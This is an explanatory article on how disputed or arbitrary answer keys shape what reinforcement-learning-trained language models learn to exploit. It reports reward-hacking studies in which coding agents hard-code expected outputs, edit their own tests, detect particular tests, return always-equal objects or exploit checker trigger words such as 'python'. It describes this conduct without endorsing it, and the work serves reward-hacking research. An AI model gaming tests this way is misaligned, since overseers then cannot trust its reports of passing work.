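# How contested or ambiguous ground truth changes what reinforcement learning learns to exploit

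## Answer keys, disagreement and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, once a model can write fluent text and follow instructions. The reward usually comes from comparing the model's response with a stored answer, running the response against a set of tests, or using a second model to predict how much people would like it.

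Each of these depends on a judgment somebody made earlier about what the right answer is, what a program has to do, or which of two replies is better. People often disagree about such things, and some questions have more than one right answer. Even so, the record normally keeps only one answer, and the model is trained against it.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In each training cycle, the policy receives a prompt, such as a math problem, and draws several responses at random according to those probabilities, so the responses differ. Each response receives a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded responses more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so, and the next cycle starts from the adjusted policy.

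A common choice of algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average reward of a group of G responses to the same prompt. A response with reward rᵢ then has the advantage

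Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of the G rewards. The advantage tells how far a response scored above or below the others in its group, in units of the group's spread. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one less.

If six of eight responses to a prompt match the stored answer, and each match earns a reward of 1 and each miss 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each match then has an advantage of +0.58 and each miss −1.73. If only two match, each match has an advantage of +1.73 and each miss −0.58. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect on the update than a common one. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, writes the formula with a tiny constant added to the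 standard deviation, which keeps the division defined in that case. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail.

Many training runs also include a KL penalty, a term that charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The training objective becomes

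average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(policy probability / reference model probability) over the responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares the textbook's title, explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward. They also give the policy that maximises the objective, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

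That solution depends heavily on β. Suppose the reference model gives two answers 50% each, and only one of them earns a reward of 1. With β = 1, the probability of the rewarded answer rises to 73%. With β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, its odds grow by a factor of about 70 billion. GRPO rescales rewards, so the second figure is not exact for it, but a penalty that small does little to stop a policy from settling on whichever answer is rewarded. Some recent work drops the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools for mathematics.

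### Two sources of reward

In mathematics and programming, the reward mostly comes from a verifier, a program or model that compares a response with an answer key. The key is either the single stored answer to a problem or the test suite that a program has to pass. This is cheap and needs no person to look at the responses during training, but it relies on the key being right. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human judgments on steps of mathematical reasoning. These errors occur in fields where a right answer normally exists and an expert with time could find it.

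Developers use a reward model for tasks that no stored answer could grade, such as giving advice or creative writing. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to give each response a score. In the usual statistical form, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, so it depends only on the gap between them. The policy then trains to produce responses that score higher. When several annotators judge the same pair, standard practice is to keep the majority's choice, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), so here too a vote often becomes a single label before training starts.

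### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of systems software, showing them one suite of tests and holding back another. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs, which can pass the visible tests but is useless for compiling anything else. A cruder hack is possible in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a test environment where an agent can edit the files that contain the tests.

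Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define hacking as training that shifts probability towards responses that raise the proxy reward and lower the true objective. The true objective is what the developers want from a response, and the proxy reward is the number that training uses in its place. This definition is easy to apply to the compiler because everyone agrees on what a compiler is for. It is much harder to apply where informed people want different things from the same response or read the same request in different ways.

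### Why annotators differ

An annotator is anyone who labels data, such as a crowd worker, a trained linguist or a physician. When two annotators label the same item differently, the cause can be a slip, missing knowledge, wording that allows several answers, or a difference in values or taste. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) sorts disagreements about offensive language into four similar categories, while *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) adds a fifth for labels from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system used in place of people on questions of taste.

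The simplest disagreements come from slips, when an annotator tires, misreads the text or judges by a keyword. In the data of Sandri and colleagues, for example, one annotator marked a harmless tweet about art as offensive. A correct label exists in these cases, and a second careful look will generally find it.

When annotators disagree because they lack knowledge, there is also a fact to uncover, but looking more closely at the item may not be enough. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Annotators who cannot see the author have to guess, however diligent they are. The remedy is more information or a better-informed judge. Extra votes can even make matters worse, because the true experts on a complex task may be outnumbered, as Xu and Jurgens (2026) observe in *Beyond Consensus*.

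Ambiguous wording can make two answers to the same item right. In a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", an annotator can defend labelling *Berlin* as either "location" or "organisation", unless the instructions say how to label a city that stands for a government. Zhang and colleagues found the same ambiguity in requests to chatbots. In one response to the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", the chatbot introduced itself as a database server, while the other response displayed a database's command prompt. Careful reading of such an item shows that both answers are right, but only a change to the item or its instructions will settle which one the key should hold.

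People with different values and tastes can disagree even when the instructions are clear and everybody has the same information. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. Some people prefer the long reply and others the short one. A contested item is one on which careful, informed annotators still disagree. More careful annotation will show how many annotators hold each view, but it will not make any of those views wrong.

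Sandri and colleagues had a linguist examine 1,518 tweets on which five annotators had split 3 to 2 over whether the text was offensive. The main cause of disagreement was subjectivity in 996 cases, ambiguity in 302, missing information in 218 and carelessness in 2. About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause. The carelessness figure understates the problem among annotators in general, because the dataset's makers had screened out poor workers and the linguist was inferring the annotators' reasons from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues studied chatbot comparisons and found diverging preferences in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

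*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments, used a more direct method and had annotators review their own disagreements. They had first chosen identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked cases where different answers were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Asking annotators to review their answers can therefore resolve many apparent disagreements, but not all of them.

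Few datasets include that step, and the votes alone do not show why annotators disagreed. One partial test is to give the same item to the same person again. An annotator who changes their answer was probably unsure or careless, while one who repeats it probably holds a view. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes this kind of check to separate real differences of perspective from difficulty, ambiguity and error. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Harvey and colleagues cite a count showing that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics report such a test.

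### A 60/40 item and its key

Suppose an item has two possible answers, A and B. Of all potential annotators, 60% would answer A and 40% would answer B, all out of settled opinion and none by mistake. A dataset builder draws five annotators at random and stores the majority label, the answer most of them chose. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes majority votes among three to five annotators as typical for benchmarks in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

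The key is A if at least three of the five answer A. The probability of exactly three is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346, of exactly four 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259, and of all five 0.6⁵ = 0.078, for a total of 0.683. So the key is A about 68% of the time and B about 32%, depending on which five people answer. In about 9% of draws all five agree, whether on A or on B, and the item appears undisputed.

With more annotators, the key would more reliably record the popular answer. With 100 votes, A wins about 97% of the time. But the key would still penalize the answer that 40% of careful people give.

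Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, ran something close to this experiment on real data. They took items from two inference datasets whose label rested on three votes out of five, and collected 100 new votes on each. The majority changed on 25% of 1,514 items from one dataset and 32% of 1,599 from the other. These items were deliberately chosen as the closest calls, and the changes amount to about 4% and 5% of the full sets they came from. The rates are also below the 40% expected if the population split 60/40 on every item. When five independent votes between two answers split 3 to 2, the chance that the key holds the less popular answer equals that answer's share of the population.

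A narrow vote among five annotators can differ from the vote of a larger group. Three of the original five annotators said that "A woman is listening to music" follows from a description of a woman wearing headphones, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said the description leaves it open. On another item with a 3 to 2 vote, about a person gliding under a parachute, the new annotators split 50 to 50. A third item, from a dataset that had kept only one label per question, is very close to the 60/40 case. Asked which of two events better explains how a hiker called Sadie reached the peak, the new annotators favoured the first by 58 to 42, but the stored key is the second.

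Once an answer key exists, the disagreement behind it is usually no longer visible. Three of the ten annotation-team members whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but they still needed a single label for each because the next stage of their project required one. A verifier treats such a label like the answer to an arithmetic problem. If six of a policy's eight responses to the 60/40 item are A and two are B, each B gets an advantage of −1.73 when the key is A and +1.73 when the key is B.

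A policy would probably find it hard to exploit chance in the vote, because to profit from an error it needs something in the prompt or in its own response that predicts the error, or enough repetitions of the same item to memorise the key. But keys may also predictably favour the readings and tastes of the people who made them, and a policy could learn that bias. It is also unclear what would count as exploitation. A policy might always answer A, guess which answer the dataset's makers stored, or report that opinion is divided. The definition of reward hacking does not settle which of these is cheating until somebody decides what the item was for.

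## Which reward errors a policy can learn to exploit

A verifier can reward a wrong response (a false positive) or withhold the reward from a correct one (a false negative). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it rewards, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it does not reward.

These rates measure how often errors occur, but not which responses they affect. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, so that every wrong response has the same chance of being accepted. It is systematic if it also depends on some property of the question or the response, such as a keyword, a format or a topic. A policy can learn to produce a keyword that triggers a systematic error, but it cannot trigger a random one. Most of the experiments on this difference use mathematics or programming, where a right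 answer exists and researchers can add errors of a known kind to a reliable verifier. The end of this section covers contested items, which have no such answer.

### Random errors

Suppose the errors are random and the reward is 1 or 0. A right response then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = (1 − FNR) − FPR = 1 − FPR − FNR

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones.

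GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, s. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage of right responses therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by J/s, where J is the difference between their average rewards. For a policy that is right half the time, a perfect verifier gives a gap of 2. An FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% reduce J from 1 to 0.7 and the gap to 1.4. The gap shrinks more on hard problems. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, the same error rates cut the gap from 3.3 to 1.6, because 18 of every 100 responses earn the reward wrongly and only 9 earn it rightly.

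Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for p, the probability that the policy answers a prompt wrongly. In its simplest form, with η for the learning rate, p changes over time as

dp/dt = −η × (J/s) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the reward gives no direction and the policy drifts. If it is negative, wrong answers take over. When J is positive, its size affects only the speed of learning, which the paper describes as "rate, not fate". At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress.

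To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdict on each response at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 steps it solved the following shares, averaged over five runs:

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
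| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts, and a slightly negative J is enough to ruin the model. The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because of s. At the model's starting accuracy, a verifier that makes only false negatives rewards few responses, all of them correct. Its J/s is about 1.6, compared with 0.7 for the verifier that makes only false positives, although groups of eight responses narrow the difference.

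The claim about the end point has weaker support. The runs with errors were still behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where they would have ended. They also set the KL penalty to zero. In their analysis, a policy trained with a penalty settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a smaller J leaves it closer to the reference model. More training would not close the gap with a policy trained at a larger J. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty in which random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

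### Errors that cover a whole question

A mistake in an answer key affects every response to the question. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, imitated this by flipping the rewards for whole questions, so that every right answer earned 0 and every wrong answer earned 1. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, without a KL penalty, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model's score rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with correct rewards, and to 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. Training failed when 50% of questions were flipped.

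J helps explain why the errors did so little harm. It is −1 on the 40% of questions that were flipped, where training pushes the policy towards wrong answers, and +1 on the rest. The average is 0.2, which is still positive, and because the same parameters answer all the questions, what the policy learns from the unflipped majority carries over to the flipped ones. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this carry-over in a run where half the answer keys were wrong. Early in training, the policy's most common answer became correct more often, at a similar pace on wrongly and correctly keyed problems. Later, the wrongly keyed problems fell behind.

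Tolerance for reward errors depends heavily on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions were flipped, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Researchers disagree about whether errors on whole questions do more harm than errors on single responses. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single responses only thins out the reward and slows training. But in another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping 10% of single responses lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of the clean run.

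Another result also calls for caution about Qwen's 72%. Lv and colleagues trained the same model on a reward that never checked the answer and only counted phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer. Since this reward did almost as well at its peak, much of the improvement in these experiments must come from abilities the model already had, which even a poor reward can bring out. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that gains from noisy rewards on Qwen2.5 do not transfer to the Llama and OLMo model families. This matters for the whole literature because 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model.

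A flipped reward is also an unusual kind of wrong key because it gives credit for any wrong answer, while a real wrong key gives credit for one particular answer. Yang and colleagues point out that the effect of a real wrong key depends on whether the policy ever gives that answer. If it never does, all responses earn 0 and the item only wastes computation, but if it sometimes does, training reinforces the error. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the keys were wrong. Llama models reached high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had fitted the wrong keys.

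### Errors with a trigger

In all these experiments, the policy could make a reward error more likely only by matching a wrong answer key. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can check every answer exactly. They built a different fault into each version of the checker. One version accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any response containing "python". Other versions accepted answers that were close but wrong, or rejected right answers written in a particular format.

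They trained two models for up to 500 steps, using a variant of GRPO. Accuracy on new problems, measured on single attempts (pass@1), came out as follows:

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
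| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three ways training falls short. In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the clean result. In a plateau, accuracy stops rising too early. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes to almost zero. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo ended well short of its clean result when the checker rejected half of the model's correct answers. The false positives in the last three rows caused plateaus or collapse.

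A policy can usually learn to work around a systematic false negative. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

False positives are more harmful than false negatives because they reward the policy for staying wrong. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time and 5% of its responses contain the trigger word, regardless of whether they are right. The starting FPR is 5%, so J is high, at 0.95. But every response with the trigger word earns a reward of 1, while the group average is 0.24, so its advantage is +1.78. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises the FPR. Once every response contains the word, all of them earn the same reward and learning stops. This happened with "Certainly",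 which the models put before otherwise ordinary working.

The word "python" led the models to a different habit: writing Python-like code and making up its output, since they had no way to run it. Qwen's accuracy fell from about 21% to 0.6%, which J cannot explain. This checker never rejected a right answer, so its FNR was zero and J could not fall below zero. Under the rule for random errors, training should at worst have made no progress. The rule fails because it assumes that all wrong responses have the same chance of being accepted, whereas here the accepted ones were all of one kind and training could produce more of them.

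### Which triggers catch on

To find out why some triggers do more damage, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage of the responses that contain it, computed from the exact checker's scores. If four of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in two right responses and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of +0.33. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in better responses.

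They then trained OLMo separately on 51 three-word triggers and found that the outcome depended on both the phrase's conditional advantage and its initial frequency. "To the result" initially appeared in 12.1% of responses and had a conditional advantage of +0.27; training levelled off at 68% accuracy. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but its conditional advantage was −0.13, and the model ended up repeating the prompt and scored 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but initially appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It disappeared before it could spread, and the model reached 89%, about as high as with a sound checker. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could still spread, because reinforcing genuine progress also reinforced them.

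A low error rate at the start therefore does not reliably predict a good result. In another test, one version of the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the true value, and a second version accepted them on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at first but produced worse models, probably because it steadily pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. The same trigger can also ruin one model and have no effect on another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so it never triggered the fault.

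In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied a policy rewarded by a language model judge. For each pattern the policy might exploit, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted the first exploited pattern in only six of those runs. All the exploitation happened on hard prompts, where an accepted exploit is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group and so has a large advantage. The study used a single small policy, and the researchers had to add the patterns to its earlier training data because it almost never produced them by itself.

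In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus for particular words, a set format, a blessing or self-praise. They tested these four biases on two open-ended datasets, and the policy exploited six of the eight combinations, after between 68 and 478 steps. It tended to find a bias sooner if the favoured feature already correlated with good responses early in training. The researchers suspect that the other two went unexploited because the policy rarely produced the favoured feature. A policy can thus learn a grader's consistent preference, even on tasks with no single right answer, as long as it sometimes satisfies that preference by accident.

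In their survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi also find that the kind of error a verifier makes matters more than how often it errs. Random errors usually slow training, while false positives that a policy can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that are tied to particular questions, and that the policy cannot trigger, reduce accuracy gradually or have a bounded effect. The training setups differ too much to compare the sizes of these effects, so the survey supports a general pattern but not predictions about any given run. The results also depend on the training budget, the KL penalty and the model.

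### Coin tosses and habits in contested keys

A policy has no influence over which questions it receives or what their keys contain, but when a key is contested, it does choose which of the competing answers to give. A contested key is therefore not simply an error that the policy cannot trigger. None of the experiments above used items chosen because careful annotators disagree, so the argument that follows is inferred from their results rather than tested directly. It depends on whether the keys of different items have anything in common.

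In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 contested items, each item has two defensible answers, one longer than the other. The policy starts by giving each answer half the time, so in a group of eight responses, four match the answer key and get an advantage of +1, and the other four get −1.

Suppose first that each key is an independent coin toss. About 500 items reward the longer answer and about 500 the shorter one, so the average advantage of a longer answer is zero, give or take about 0.03 by chance. The same holds for any other rule, such as choosing the more formal answer or the one listed first. On new items, every rule is rewarded 50% of the time. With only two possible answers, swapping the key flips the reward. This is therefore the case Lv and colleagues tested when they flipped the reward on half the questions, and their model learned nothing useful.

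The policy could still memorise the 1,000 keys if training repeated the items often enough. This would raise the training reward but would not help on items the policy had never seen. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which studies image classifiers, notes that a model can predict randomly labelled examples correctly only by memorising them.

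Now suppose the annotators tend to favor longer answers, so that 80% of the keys contain the longer answer. The policy's reward still starts at 50%, so its initial average score doesn't distinguish this case from the coin tosses. But longer answers now have an advantage of +1 on 800 items and −1 on 200, an average of +0.6. A policy that always gives the longer answer earns 80%, and should earn the same on new items from the same annotators. Its score rises by 30 percentage points, but its answers are no better, since both answers to each item were defensible.

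Errors add up when they share a direction and largely cancel when they are scattered. Some evidence for this comes from outside reinforcement learning. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) describes tests in which a model classified requests using labelled examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell 13.2 points more when all the wrong labels named the same rival category than when they were spread over several.

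A policy can also learn one annotator's convention. Suppose 300 items resemble the sentence about Berlin, in which a city's name stands for a government, and one annotator labelled every one of them "location". A policy that always answers "location" matches all 300 labels, whereas it would match about 150 if an independent coin toss had decided each label. "Organisation" is also correct, but the key always marks it wrong. The policy learns to avoid these false negatives, much as Qwen learned to avoid English. Whether this is hacking depends on the purpose of the items. The policy has learned the intended task if users want labels that follow the convention, but if they want any correct reading, it has learned to avoid half of the correct answers.

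Accepting both answers would remove the false negatives, but it would not necessarily preserve variety in the policy's answers. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, a policy with several right answers ends up giving only the one it was most likely to give at the start. Which answer it gives then depends on its earlier training rather than on the answer key.

Most contested items are not evenly split. For the 60/40 item described earlier, the key is A about 68% of the time, so if A counts as the right answer, both error rates are about 32% and J is 0.37. The theory of random errors predicts that, over many such items, the policy will learn to always give the more popular answer, provided it can tell which one that is. That would be a success on an arithmetic problem, but here it means the policy stops giving an answer that 40% of careful people hold.

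Real habits will rarely hold every time, and a policy may not exploit a trigger that works only sometimes. Egashira and colleagues found that models did not exploit "python" when it earned the false reward only half the time. But those models had a better alternative, because in arithmetic a right answer always earns the reward. On a contested item, no answer is certain to earn it. Even if only 55% of the keys contain the longer answer, choosing it is still the best rule available, with an average advantage of +0.1, though the policy will learn such a weak preference slowly.

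Adding more graders does not necessarily remove a bias, since the graders may share it. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. If the answer key is instead the policy's own most common answer, any bias in the key comes from the policy itself.

The rest of the dataset can stop a policy from learning a habit that contested items reward. Suppose 1,000 contested items belong to a set of 10,000, and on the other 9,000, longer answers are wrong slightly more often than shorter ones. An average advantage of −0.07 for longer answers on those 9,000 would be enough to cancel the +0.6 on the contested items. But this works only if the policy treats all items alike. If it can recognise contested items, perhaps because they ask for an opinion, it can give longer answers to those and behave normally on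 the rest.

The check also weakens as training goes on. Once the policy gets an ordinary item right in all eight responses, the item no longer affects the update. A contested item can still be marked right in some responses and wrong in others as long as the policy's answers vary. As the policy improves on ordinary items, a larger share of the remaining signal therefore comes from contested keys.

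## Do ambiguous tasks draw more reward hacking?

Coding agents have hacked far more often on problems whose tests reject correct programs, although the evidence covers only a few such problems. It comes from EvilGenie, a test environment where agents can edit their own tests, which includes 154 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. Gabor and colleagues classed nine of these as ambiguous, either because the tests accept only one of several valid outputs or because some tests break the problem's own rules.

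Each agent had ten minutes in a folder that held the problem statement, a solution file to edit, test cases with their expected outputs, and the script that runs them. The researchers kept back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. An agent could therefore look up the expected outputs and write them into its program, a hack known as hard-coding. Three commercial agents produced these results:

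| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, 145 unambiguous problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Honest and correct, unambiguous | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest and correct, ambiguous | 22.2% | 11.1% | 22.2% |

The hard-coding rates on ambiguous problems are based on counts of four, three and two out of nine. With so few problems, the true rate for Codex could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 73%. But chance is a poor explanation for the gap, because if Codex were equally likely to hard-code on both kinds of problem, a split this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000.

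The way the researchers found the nine ambiguous problems may have widened the gap. GPT-5 picked out seven in an initial screening, and the researchers added two while reviewing runs, mainly ones that a detector had flagged. A problem could therefore join the ambiguous group because an agent had hard-coded it. Even if Codex hard-coded both added problems, moving them back to the unambiguous group would leave hard-coding in 2 of 7 ambiguous problems and 3 of 147 unambiguous ones, which is still a large difference.

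### Why an arbitrary key makes hard-coding pay

One of the ambiguous problems gives a number N and asks for two whole numbers, A and M, such that N is the smallest positive n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 1, M can be 1 and A can be any whole number from 1 to 10¹⁸, but the tests accept only A = 20250126, which looks like a date. A program can be right for every N and still fail. The test script then prints the expected output beside the program's own, and copying the expected output is almost the only way to pass.

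In other ambiguous problems, the answer key follows an unstated rule, such as always giving the alphabetically first valid answer. An agent can infer the rule from the tests and write a general program that follows it, so it can pass without hard-coding answers.

If a developer trained a policy on items with arbitrary answer keys, only hard-coding the expected outputs would earn the reward. If seven of eight responses were correct programs and the eighth hard-coded the outputs, the eighth would have an advantage of +2.65. On an ordinary problem, six programs might be correct, one might hard-code the outputs and one might fail. Seven responses would then earn the reward, and hard-coding would have the same advantage as a correct program, only +0.38.

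Training runs on ordinary coding problems fit this account. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), policies trained without a monitor learned to hack in every run on a hard set of problems, but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, where hacking also began later. The paper attributes the difference to the policy finding more honest solutions that earn reward on easier problems. An arbitrary answer key stops honest solutions from earning reward, even on problems the policy can solve.

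This also means that the EvilGenie gap might have little to do with ambiguity. Agents may hack whenever they can't solve a task honestly. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts, such as a hidden file containing the solution, in puzzles including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi. Most of the five models they tested took the shortcuts more often as the puzzles got harder.

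In EvilGenie, agents hard-coded outputs more often on ambiguous problems even when only the problems they failed to solve honestly are counted, which suggests that failure alone does not explain the hard-coding. Codex produced no honest, correct solution for 33 unambiguous problems and seven ambiguous ones, and it hard-coded outputs for one of the 33 and four of the seven. Claude Code hard-coded outputs for 3 of 84 such unambiguous problems and 3 of 8 ambiguous ones. The comparison is rough because an agent that cannot find an algorithm can sometimes write a heuristic, a program that works only for some inputs, as Claude Code did for 30 of the unambiguous problems. A heuristic may pass some tests of a hard problem, but it does not help an agent guess an arbitrary number.

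### Disputes over what counts as a hack

Ambiguous problems also make hacking harder to identify. One program computed the right number and looked up how many decimal places the tests required for that output. GPT-5, acting as a judge, classified this as hacking, but the researchers did not. Another program was written to return wrong answers because a faulty test required them. The researchers classified this as hacking, but GPT-5, which was not shown the tests, did not.

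Across the submissions from Codex and Claude Code, GPT-5's judgments differed from the researchers' on 4 of 18 ambiguous cases and 1 of 290 unambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent that "fixed" the tests to accept every correct output might be helping its user.

People disagree about such cases as well. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), two team members independently judged whether agents had earned each of 39 passing results. They agreed on 34, and one was consistently harsher than the other. A measured hacking rate therefore depends partly on who applies the label, especially on ambiguous tasks.

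EvilGenie also tested finished models without training them on these problems, so its results show how already-trained models behave, not what a policy would learn from an ambiguous key. In a second round of tests on ten models, newer Claude reasoning models hacked less than older ones on both kinds of problem, so the behaviour depends on the model as well as the key.

### Tests that contradict the task

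*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studies plainly wrong answer keys by altering existing coding tasks in two ways. A one-off change gives a single test a wrong expected output, such as 3 where the right count is 2. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected output, so that no ordinary program can pass both. Any pass counts as cheating, because the instructions tell the agent to follow the task description and, in the strictest version, to stop and report any flawed test.

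GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, which uses real bugs from large software projects. It cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compares as equal to any text.

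The agent's instructions and options strongly affected these rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option lowered the rate much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks.

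On the altered LiveCodeBench tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%, but the same models hard-coded 44% and 33% of the ambiguous problems in EvilGenie. Gabor and colleagues compare these results and suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an output that is a correct alternative than one that is wrong. That may be so, but the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* could explain the difference by itself.

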